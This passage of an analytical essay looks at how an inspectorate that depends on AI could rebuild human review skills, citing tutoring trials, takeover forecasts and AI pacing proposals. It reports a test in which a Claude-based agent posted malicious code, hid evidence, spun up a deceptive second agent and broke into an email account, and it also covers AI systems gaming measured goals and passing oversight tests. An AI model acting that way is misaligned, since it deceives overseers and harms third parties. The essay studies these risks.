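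Seven months is therefore a reasonable first estimate of how long a large organisation needs to change AI suppliers when its leaders firmly order the change and it has several competitors to choose from. The Pentagon did not have to find out how quickly analysts could resume the work themselves. Conditions for doing so would have been fairly favourable, because Claude had been in use for only about two years and many people who had done the work without it were probably still there.

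Some managers were making it harder to go back to working without AI. Another official told Vincent that staff had to run every product through AI at least once before bringing it to a meeting. That rule is a good way to teach people to use AI, but an inspectorate that wanted to preserve human skills would have to make staff do some cases without AI.

Michael called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". A second supplier would protect an inspectorate against a bankruptcy or a contract dispute, but it would help much less if both suppliers' systems missed the same faults.

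An inspectorate could also lose an AI system that works well. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over terms of use, and the legal argument continued after the work had begun to move elsewhere. A federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), and in October a group of former officials asked the court to reconsider (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026).

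The Pentagon could keep using Claude while it prepared the replacements. An inspectorate that had just learned that its AI system was missing dangerous faults could not safely do the same for seven months, so it would need people to review at least its most dangerous cases straight away.

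## Whether AI tutoring and recorded knowledge speed relearning

If an inspectorate needed human reviewers immediately, it would have to rely at first on the people who could still do the work while it trained the rest. Shorter training would make a big difference, and two American military projects suggest that software can at least halve the training time in some jobs. Both projects started by studying experts, then gave trainees many realistic faults to find.

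### The Digital Tutor

The Digital Tutor is a 16-week computer-based course for new US Navy sailors who will look after ships' computer networks. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, developed it with the Navy. In *Accelerating Development of Expertise*, Fletcher and Morrison (2014) describe five evaluations of the course. Their employer, the Institute for Defense Analyses, ran the last four as an independent assessor.

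The final evaluation, in spring 2012, compared 12 graduates of the tutor with 12 graduates of a 35-week classroom course and 12 working technicians. The technicians had 9.6 years' experience on average, and their commands had picked them as especially capable. Teams of three spent two and a half days repairing faults on networks that ran the Navy's own software. The faults came from a database of more than 20,000 requests for help that technicians on ships had sent ashore because they couldn't solve the problems themselves.

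| | Digital Tutor graduates | Experienced technicians | Classroom graduates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problems attempted | 140 | 100 | 87 |
| Problems solved | 104 | 52 | 33 |
| Harmful changes left behind, per problem attempted | 0.30 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Score on a separate security exercise | 44% | 69% | 45% |

The tutor's graduates solved twice as many problems as the experienced technicians and did less damage while working on them. They did worse only on security, for which the developers had lost their best teacher.

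There were only four teams in each group, but the difference in repairs is much too large to be due to chance. It is less clear that the difference reflects expertise. A commenter on the LessWrong post *DARPA Digital Tutor* worried that the developers knew how the Navy would test the sailors and taught to the test. That may be true, but a course that taught people to fix faults that real technicians had failed to fix would still be useful. Technicians on large ships also tend to specialise, so a broad test favoured recent graduates. Fletcher and Morrison report no later test of the same sailors, so we don't know how much they remembered a year later.

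A follow-up project gives some evidence that the skills were useful outside the test. In it, 97 military veterans, most of them unemployed and few with any computing experience, took an 18-week civilian version. Nobody dropped out for academic reasons. Six months after graduating, all but one of those who had looked for computing work had found it. Their median salary was $73,000, roughly what a network administrator with three to five years' experience earned. The project had no comparison group.

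To build the tutor, the developers auditioned computing experts by having each teach a student for half an hour, and chose 24. These experts taught nearly all of a 16-week course, mostly one to one, while the developers recorded them. Finding the experts and running this course took about half the project's money. Afterwards, programmers worked with the experts to turn the recordings into software.

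The finished software set problems on real Navy systems and tracked each step the trainee took. It rarely gave a correct answer or a direct hint. When trainees got stuck, it reviewed what they already knew with them and had them explain why something had or had not worked. Those who learned quickly got harder problems instead of finishing early.

People still did part of the teaching. Navy instructors ran a two-hour study hall every day, and the software referred trainees to a person when it couldn't resolve their difficulty. These instructors were not outstanding experts. After four weeks, an early group of trainees scored 126 on a written test on which the school's instructors averaged 96. An inspectorate could therefore perhaps have ordinary staff run such a course day to day, and save its few good reviewers for live cases and the hardest questions.

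### A computer course that taught much less

The Navy had already put its basic training for the same job on computers. Sailors worked through a fixed series of screens at their own pace, finished in about ten weeks on average, and then went straight to the fleet.

In November 2010, sailors who had completed seven weeks of the unfinished Digital Tutor averaged 208 points on a written test. Graduates of a 19-week classroom course averaged 146, and graduates of the older computer course about 65. The last group did so badly that the evaluators excused them from the practical tests.

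Computer delivery doesn't by itself make training faster or better. Sailors finished the older course quickly but knew less than half as much as those taught in the classroom, at least on this test. An inspectorate under pressure could easily buy something similar, because slides with a quiz are much cheaper than recording 24 experts. Completion rates would look good, and nobody would find out how little the trainees knew until they tried a real review.

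### Sherlock

The US Air Force built an earlier tutor, Sherlock, for technicians who repair electronic equipment from F-15 fighters. The technicians attach a suspect unit to a large test station, which sends it signals and measures the response. Sometimes the test station itself is faulty, and the technician has to work out which of its many circuits has failed.

In *Success in Tutoring Electronic Troubleshooting*, Parker explains that technicians learned troubleshooting slowly on the job because the repair shop's priority was to keep aircraft flying. The most experienced people did the difficult repairs, so novices missed the practice. The Air Force had also tried giving technicians step-by-step instructions and machines that diagnosed their own faults. Parker thought these gave technicians a false sense of security and kept them from developing the expertise they would need for faults the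 designers had not foreseen. Reviewers who start their careers supervising an AI system would be in much the same position as these technicians.

Sherlock let trainees practise on 34 simulated faults in order of difficulty. They could ask for hints at up to five levels, starting with a summary of what they had done and ending with detailed instructions for the next step.

The first trial matched 32 technicians at two bases in pairs by skill and randomly assigned one of each pair to the tutor. The tutored group used it for about 20 hours over three weeks, while the others continued their ordinary on-the-job training. Afterwards, the tutored group scored about 20 points higher on a test in which technicians talked through how they would find a fault. The tutored technicians had 28 months' experience on average but scored about as well as colleagues with more than nine years. Five to six months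 later, they were still about 15 points ahead of the untutored group.

A second version of the tutor also showed trainees how a master technician would have solved each problem. *Cognitive Technology Extends the Work Environment and Accelerates Learning in Complex Jobs* (Gott, 1995) reports a trial with 54 technicians at three bases. After the training, the researchers also tested them on Frankenstation, an invented piece of equipment that none of them had seen.

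| Average score when talking through a fault | Untutored | Tutored | Masters with about ten years' experience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar equipment, first test | 59 | 95 | 85 |
| Familiar equipment, second test | 58 | 91 | 86 |
| Unfamiliar equipment | 55 | 82 | 91 |

The last row matters most for an inspectorate, because a reviewer who could find only the faults she had practised on would be of little use with a new reactor design. The tutored technicians had clearly learned something general. But the masters, who scored lower than them on familiar equipment, scored higher on unfamiliar equipment, so a few weeks of tutoring had not replaced ten years of experience.

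Scores in the untutored group also varied far more. Some untutored technicians were already good, and the tutor probably helped mainly by bringing the weaker ones up to their level. An inspectorate that already selects its recruits carefully should expect less from such a tutor.

Sherlock's trainees already knew the equipment and had two or three years in the job, so they resemble lapsed reviewers more closely than the Navy's new recruits do. But neither project retrained experts who had stopped practising. Lapsed reviewers might improve more quickly, because people relearn faster than they learn, or they might improve less, because they have less left to learn.

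### Allowing for the time to build the tutor

The Digital Tutor's developers had one week of instruction ready in the spring of 2009, four weeks in April 2010, seven in November 2010, and all 16 by the spring of 2012. The other 15 weeks therefore took them about three years, even with DARPA's money and plenty of working experts to record. Sherlock came out of a research programme that lasted more than ten years.

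The table applies this to the worked example with one trainee per expert, on the guess that a tutor would halve the training period to two years. The Digital Tutor's sailors learned much faster than that, but a reviewer also has to take part in real reviews, which can't be hurried in the same way.

| Case | Years to full strength |
| --- | --- |
| No tutor | 18.5 |
| Tutor ready at the start | 7.4 |
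| Tutor takes three years to build, ordinary training continues meanwhile | 9.2 |
| Tutor takes three years to build, all other training stops meanwhile | 11.5 |

Even the last case is seven years faster than having no tutor, so building one late would still be worthwhile. Building it early would save another two to four years and be easier, because more experts would be available to record.

A modern language model could probably write exercises and hold tutorial conversations with far less programming, which might shorten the three years a good deal. Developers would still have to find good reviewers and record how they teach, and that work was about half the cost of the Digital Tutor.

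### Language models as tutors

Since the Digital Tutor, researchers have run many trials of tutors based on language models, mostly with school and university students. The results depend heavily on whether the software makes learners try a problem before it helps them.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students practised mathematics with ChatGPT. Compared with students who never had it, those with unrestricted access did better during practice but worse in a later exam without AI, and they didn't notice the harm. A version that gave hints instead of full answers prevented the loss. This agrees with the fraction experiments by Liu and colleagues, in which people who used AI mainly to get answers did worst after losing it.

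Well-designed AI tutors can improve learning. *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning* cites a randomised trial in an undergraduate physics course, where students with an AI tutor learned more in less time than students in an active-learning class. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* reviews three trials with 281 medical students who had never done surgery. In one, students did about as well with an AI tutor as with a human expert, and in another they did better with the AI. It is fairly easy to tell whether a learner has got something right in physics, surgical skills or network repair, but harder in a safety review.

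Holding back answers has drawbacks too. Maier and colleagues cite evidence that it discourages weaker learners, and that people get around the restriction if another AI model will give them the answer. An inspectorate could block other AI models on its training computers but not on its trainees' phones.

Maier and colleagues therefore left the answers available and tried to change how people chose to use them. In their experiment, 704 people practised fractions. One group had no AI, and the others had an assistant that gave guidance first and a full solution only on request. Some of those with the assistant saw a message between problems about how much help they had been asking for and what this meant for their learning. The message roughly halved the odds that they asked for a complete answer, and raised their odds of success on a later test without AI by about 50%. An increase of that size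 would take someone from solving 70% of the problems to solving about 78%.

Offering points for using less help made no detectable difference. Participants earned ten points for a correct answer if they used no AI or got only general guidance, and one point if they asked for the full solution. They may have cared too little about the points, so this is weak evidence about what would happen if a reviewer's qualification depended on working alone. The message is still easy enough for an inspectorate to try.

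In the longest of these trials, students hardly used the tutor. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed students in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. During remedial mathematics lessons, some used Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, with an AI tutor called Khanmigo that coaches without giving answers. According to Chalkbeat, an education news outlet, the comparison group used other mathematics software and had small-group lessons with a teacher.

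Using Khan Academy raised students' national rankings in mathematics by 1.3 percentile points per term, or roughly 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations. Sal Khan, its founder, prefers a figure of 0.14, which adjusts for a full year of active use (*What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*). But Oreopoulos and Low note that the gains resemble those from Khan Academy without AI, so the exercises may account for all of the improvement.

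Almost every student tried Khanmigo, but the typical student messaged it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. The Navy's recruits worked with the Digital Tutor for six hours a day because that was their job. Trainee reviewers would be more like the recruits, but lapsed reviewers with a backlog of live cases might use an optional tutor much as the schoolchildren did.

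Building the tutor into the exercise may help, instead of leaving students to open it themselves. In a related experiment, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, had some students keep practising until they got three problems right in a row. This rule by itself did not improve later test results. Adding AI help to the routine gave the most encouraging results, though the gain was only marginally significant and mostly on material the students had already practised.

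### When nobody has recorded the experts

The Digital Tutor was weak in security, where it had no good expert to copy. The main security expert's command recalled him soon after the human-taught course began. His last-minute replacements knew less and tutored less well, so much of the subject was taught through lectures. Experienced technicians outscored that course's students on security in 2009, and outscored the finished software's graduates three years later. Those graduates did no better on security than sailors taught in the classroom.

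This result covers only one subject in one course, and the gap between the tutor's graduates and the technicians could be chance. It still suggests that a tutor for safety reviews, even one that was excellent on structures, might be poor on earthquakes if the last good seismologist had left before anyone recorded her teaching.

A language model can't necessarily fill gaps in an institution's records from what it has read. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) argue in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* that these models learn mainly from finished work, such as papers and published code, because people rarely record their abandoned attempts or the objections that changed their minds. They don't test this claim by experiment, and models can also learn by trial and error when a computer can check the result. But an inspectorate's files also contain mostly finished work, such as the final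 report on a plant, and seldom record the suspicions that proved unfounded or the reason a reviewer stopped believing a calculation.

The obvious remedy is to record experts while they teach, because a learner's mistakes make an expert explain things that she would not think to mention in a retirement interview of the kind Livermore recorded. An inspectorate could have its best reviewers take a few recruits through old cases one to one, keep the recordings, and note each mistake and how the reviewer spotted it. This would train some recruits even if the inspectorate never built any software. It should also record more than one reviewer on each subject. The Digital Tutor's students often had several tutors for the same topic, to give them different perspectives. Having a second teacher also limits the damage if the first one leaves.

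If the good reviewers have already left, the inspectorate could ask retired staff or a foreign regulator's reviewers to teach instead. These teachers would need to learn any rules and plant designs that were new to them, but that should be quicker than working everything out from the files.

An inspectorate also can't simply copy the Digital Tutor from the published account. Andy Matuschak, a researcher who works on tools for learning, considers the design details "too scant to build on" (Matuschak's notes, *DARPA Digital Tutor*). Like the laser builders Collins studied, an inspectorate would do better to hire someone who had built a tutor before.

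### Learning to check AI from AI

If an inspectorate has just lost confidence in its AI system, the most convenient tutor for its trainees may be that same system or a closely related one. If the system missed a whole class of faults, it would probably not set exercises about them, and it might tell a trainee who found one that nothing was wrong, which would teach the trainee to overlook those faults too.

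There is some evidence for this from medicine. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which medical students made less accurate diagnoses after seeing misleading AI explanations than with no explanation, and their confidence no longer tracked whether they were right. Tsim and colleagues call the general problem mis-skilling, which means acquiring a flawed skill that looks like real learning. This could be worse for an inspectorate than no training, because a reviewer who knows she can't do a review will ask for help.

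The experiment used misleading explanations, so it doesn't show that AI tutors usually do this. A system that is bad at finding one kind of fault may still be good at teaching someone to check a stress calculation. The inspectorate could keep using AI to teach skills where the answers can be verified independently, and have people teach the rest.

Tsim and colleagues want human experts to audit what learners pick up from AI. That is sensible, but it takes experts' time, and a depleted inspectorate has few experts. The experts could save some of that time by auditing a sample of the AI tutor's lessons before any trainee sees them, since a mistake found then needs correcting only once.

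The Digital Tutor's trainees had another protection, because they worked on real networks. If the software had taught them a wrong repair, the network would have stayed broken. A safety case gives no such signal, so the inspectorate would have to supply one from old cases whose faults people or events at the plant had already revealed. It should keep some of these cases out of the tutor and use them only for the final examination. Otherwise a high mark might show only that trainees had learned to agree with the software.

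Buying the tutor from a different company would help if its model missed different faults from the inspectorate's AI system. The inspectorate would need to test this. By the time it stopped trusting its AI system, it would have at least a few examples of faults the system had missed. It should test any new tutor on these cases first, before trainees use it.

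## Whether oversight lost to AI could be restored in time

Even with a tutor ready at the start, the inspectorate in the worked example would need more than seven years to reach full strength. Whether that is soon enough depends on how quickly the harm from its faulty AI system grows. Some researchers fear that society as a whole could hand over control to AI and be unable to take it back. Applied to oversight bodies, their worry amounts to this argument:

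1. Oversight bodies come to depend on AI.
2. Harm builds up gradually, so nobody acts early.
3. By the time the harm is obvious, the staff who could have recognised it have left.
4. Rebuilding their expertise takes longer than the harm allows.

Much of this comes from Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and later headed safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he argued that AI would be much better at pursuing goals people can measure than the goals they really have. For example, police forces might use AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safer, and the AI might eventually do this by suppressing complaints and hiding failures. People would correct such problems for a while, but as the systems grew more complex, people would need AI to help make the corrections.

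Kulveit and colleagues introduced the term "gradual disempowerment" in 2025 for a slow loss of human influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) explains that they contrast this with a sudden loss of control. In their account, people lose influence because machines become more competitive at almost everything people do, including making decisions, and this can happen without any AI system seeking power. An inspectorate could come to depend on AI in this way through a series of staffing decisions that each looked sensible.

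### Whether slow harm leaves time to recover

Dependence on AI is not inevitable. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is using AI to speed up its reviews and still has reviewers, and the shared arrangement of human reviews costed earlier would use only about a quarter of the inspectorate's savings on staff. Competition could still push an oversight body towards dependence. Christiano expected that countries that slowed AI down would fall behind economically and militarily, and ministers would probably complain if an inspectorate were much slower than its foreign counterparts.

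People may also be slow to notice the harm. Christiano thought there might never be a point when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. He also pointed out that a society good at fixing small failures may have no medium-sized ones to serve as a warning. In November 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that risk assessment and governance were probably not mature enough to detect when things start to go wrong (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*). The nuclear laboratories' overconfidence during the testing moratorium fits this part of the argument well.

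However, harm that grows slowly enough to escape notice usually leaves years in which to respond. The argument holds only if the harm becomes irreversible before people recognise it, or if they can't stop the activity while they rebuild their expertise. Suppose the inspectorate's AI system wrongly approves ten cases a year and nobody finds out for five years. The inspectorate then has 50 faulty approvals to find, which is serious, but it can stop accepting new applications and order the most dangerous plants to shut down. The FAA did something similar when it restricted air traffic in 1981. A slow rebuild would mean long delays and lost electricity, but not necessarily more accidents.

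Stopping would be much harder in the scenario in the second half of Christiano's essay, where a war or cyberattack sets off failures in many automated systems at once. By then society relies on too many of these systems to switch them off, and he doubted that people could cope without them unless they had already made a large and expensive effort to reduce their dependence. During a war, an inspectorate that oversees automated weapons may not be able to impose delays the way one that oversees new reactors can.

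*Why do we need social singularity?* points out that the gradual scenarios all assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. A bad accident could interrupt this by leading governments to restrict AI. Restrictions would give oversight bodies more time, but would also force some of them to return work to people sooner than planned.

### Forecasts of the next three years and of 2040

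Experts disagree widely about how much time there is. In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Field 2026, *‘Sock puppets’*). That same month, Patel recorded a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

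| Forecaster | Forecast |
| --- | --- |
| Christiano | About a 10% risk of an AI takeover within a year, and a "high risk" within three years |
| Kokotajlo | More than a 50% chance that AI surpasses every human expert before 2029 |
| Erdil | A 10% to 20% chance of the same, and a median date of 2040 for full automation |

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI can greatly speed up AI research using the chips and data that companies already have. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to justify much confidence.

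These forecasts concern different events, and none is about when an oversight body would fail. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and that anyone trying to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military (Wells 2026, in *Driverless*). Qualified reviewers would be of little use after a takeover, so a rebuilding programme would have to finish before one.

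Under a short forecast, an inspectorate has less time to rebuild, but fewer of its former reviewers will have left. The table uses the worked example's figures of one trainee per expert and four years of training. It also assumes that reviewers stop doing reviews by hand when dependence begins, that 8% of them leave each year, and that a year of refresher training restores the skills of those who remain. The last column counts from the discovery that the AI system is faulty.

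| Length of dependence | Job cuts at the start | Share of reviewers back after a year | Years to full strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | None | 72% | 4.8 |
| 14 years, or until 2040 | None | 29% | 15.4 |
| 3 years | Two-thirds | 24% | 17.4 |
| 14 years, or until 2040 | Two-thirds | 10% | 28 |

The inspectorate that cuts two-thirds of its reviewers and depends on AI for three years takes longer to recover than the one that cuts nobody and depends on AI for 14 years. The claim that the knowledgeable staff will have gone is therefore weak for the next few years, unless managers cut jobs early. It is much stronger for 2040. The table probably underestimates the recovery time after 14 years of dependence, because someone who last did a review that long ago may need more than a year of refresher training.

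Oversight does not return to full strength within three years of discovery in any of the four cases. But an inspectorate that had kept its staff would have 72% of its reviewers back after one year, which should be enough for all its urgent cases.

### Proposals to buy time

Governments and AI companies could also try to slow AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September 2026 for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). In November he outlined a law under which a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve future models. He suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

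Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called this delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

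Forecasters have estimated how much time the waiting periods would gain. The first two columns of results come from Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), and the last comes from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026).

| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
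| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks this is slightly too low. The gains are small because companies would continue their research with their current best model, which would be only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's model, so they don't independently confirm each other.

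A delay of 126 days, or 18 weeks, would be just long enough for the Digital Tutor's course, but only if somebody had already built the tutor, and a new reviewer needs years. In his September essay, which Gould and Bostock quote, Amodei wrote of gaining "even an extra year or two". That would be enough to retrain former reviewers but not to train a first group of recruits. The delays would still be useful to oversight bodies that had prepared. Amodei proposed them mainly to stop AI research from accelerating out of control, so it is only a minor criticism that they are too short for training inspectors.

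Longer delays would be harder to agree on. Lifland favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and then seeking an international deal, because he thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the most powerful AI first. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, says that society may need time to strengthen oversight but lacks the tools to slow the whole industry deliberately. An inspectorate would be unwise to plan on a delay of more than a few months.

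### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models, is the best example of a government building expertise quickly. The British government set it up as a taskforce in 2023, made it the AI Safety Institute that November, and renamed it in 2025. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical staff, including people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and had published its first test results. This took about a year, similar to the time the Government Digital Service took to launch GOV.UK.

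The institute has since found behaviour that an ordinary check could easily miss. Field reports Christiano's description of a test the institute ran in 2026, in which an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a website where programmers share software. When the code's maintainer got in the way, the agent hid evidence of what it had done, created a second agent that posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable, and broke into the maintainer's email. Finding this is good evidence of the institute's skill, but it doesn't show how much else the institute missed.

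An inspectorate might take longer than the institute did to build a capable team, even with its old files and some former reviewers. The government built the institute's team from almost nothing in a year, but AI companies and universities had already trained the people the institute hired. Few employers outside the inspectorates train safety reviewers.

AI safety testing also needs fewer people than the inspectorate's work, because a few companies make most of the leading models and a small team can examine the most important ones. The inspectorate has to decide 1,000 cases a year, and 30 excellent people could review only about 6% of them. AI safety testing is so new that hardly anyone has done it for long. A gifted researcher can catch up with the leaders in a year or two, but nobody can acquire 15 years of experience with reactors that quickly.

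The institute might find it harder to repeat its success. Amodei wrote in 2026 that AI was already writing most of the code at major AI companies. If their researchers get less and less practice doing the work themselves, the institute will have fewer people to hire who can examine a model without relying on another model.

Companies can staff safety work even faster by reassigning people they already employ. Constantin reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. An inspectorate could try the same with engineers from elsewhere in government, though the engineers would need training first.

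### Restoring part of the work first

An inspectorate's reviewers could be useful before it had fully recovered. After three years of dependence on AI and deep job cuts, it would have 24% of its reviewers back within a year. If they did no teaching, they could handle about 240 of its 1,000 cases, and their impact would depend on which cases they chose.

Suppose the 100 most dangerous cases account for 70% of the possible harm, and reviewers find 80% of the faults that the AI system misses. If the reviewers chose all 240 of their cases at random, they would prevent about 19% of the harm from missed faults. If they chose the 100 most dangerous cases and a random 140 of the rest, they would prevent about 60%. Reviewing the random cases would prevent little harm directly, but it would show whether the system was also failing on ordinary cases.

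The 70% is a guess, and the benefit disappears if the inspectorate picks the wrong 100 cases. It should choose them by simple rules, such as how much radioactive material a plant holds and how many people live nearby, because a faulty AI system might also misjudge which cases are dangerous. It should draw the random sample only after the system has finished, and give reviewers the original evidence as well as the system's summary. Christiano warned in 2019 that an AI system seeking influence could learn to pass whatever test people set for it. An ordinary software fault would not do this, but the precautions take little extra work.

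It may also help to use fewer AI systems. Christiano, in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, said that people are more likely to understand AI systems if there are fewer of them and more human work goes into each one. Several inspectorates could therefore share one system and pool their experts to examine it. But a fault the experts missed would then affect all the inspectorates at once. Each inspectorate could reduce this risk by continuing to review its most dangerous cases by hand.

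### When the systems being overseen keep changing

Reactor designs change slowly, so most of what a reviewer learns in four years of training is still useful when she finishes. Training people to oversee AI is harder because AI changes faster. According to Amodei, AI went from struggling to write a single sensible line of code to doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies in only four years. A recruit who spent those four years learning to test AI would have started on systems very different from the ones she qualified to examine.

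About 70% of what Lockheed's workers had learned on older models of its airliner carried over to the new one. As a rough guide, if a new generation of AI arrived every year and the same share of expertise carried over each time, nobody could have more than about 3.3 years' worth of relevant experience, however long they had worked. A recruit would reach about three-quarters of that limit in four years. Losing veterans would therefore do less lasting damage than in nuclear safety, but the remaining staff would have to spend much of their time learning about new systems.

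An inspectorate can control when its own AI system changes by refusing to install a new version until it has passed a test on old cases. A body that oversees AI companies can't control when the companies' models change unless the law lets it delay new ones. The Straits Times reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

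Training may also not be enough if AI becomes far more capable than people. Field reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton compared human oversight of such systems to asking a five-year-old to supervise a very tough adult. If he is right, the problem would be expertise that people never had rather than expertise they had lost. The comparison is too pessimistic where results are easy to check, as with the TEA laser, but more worrying for work that is harder to check, like a safety review.
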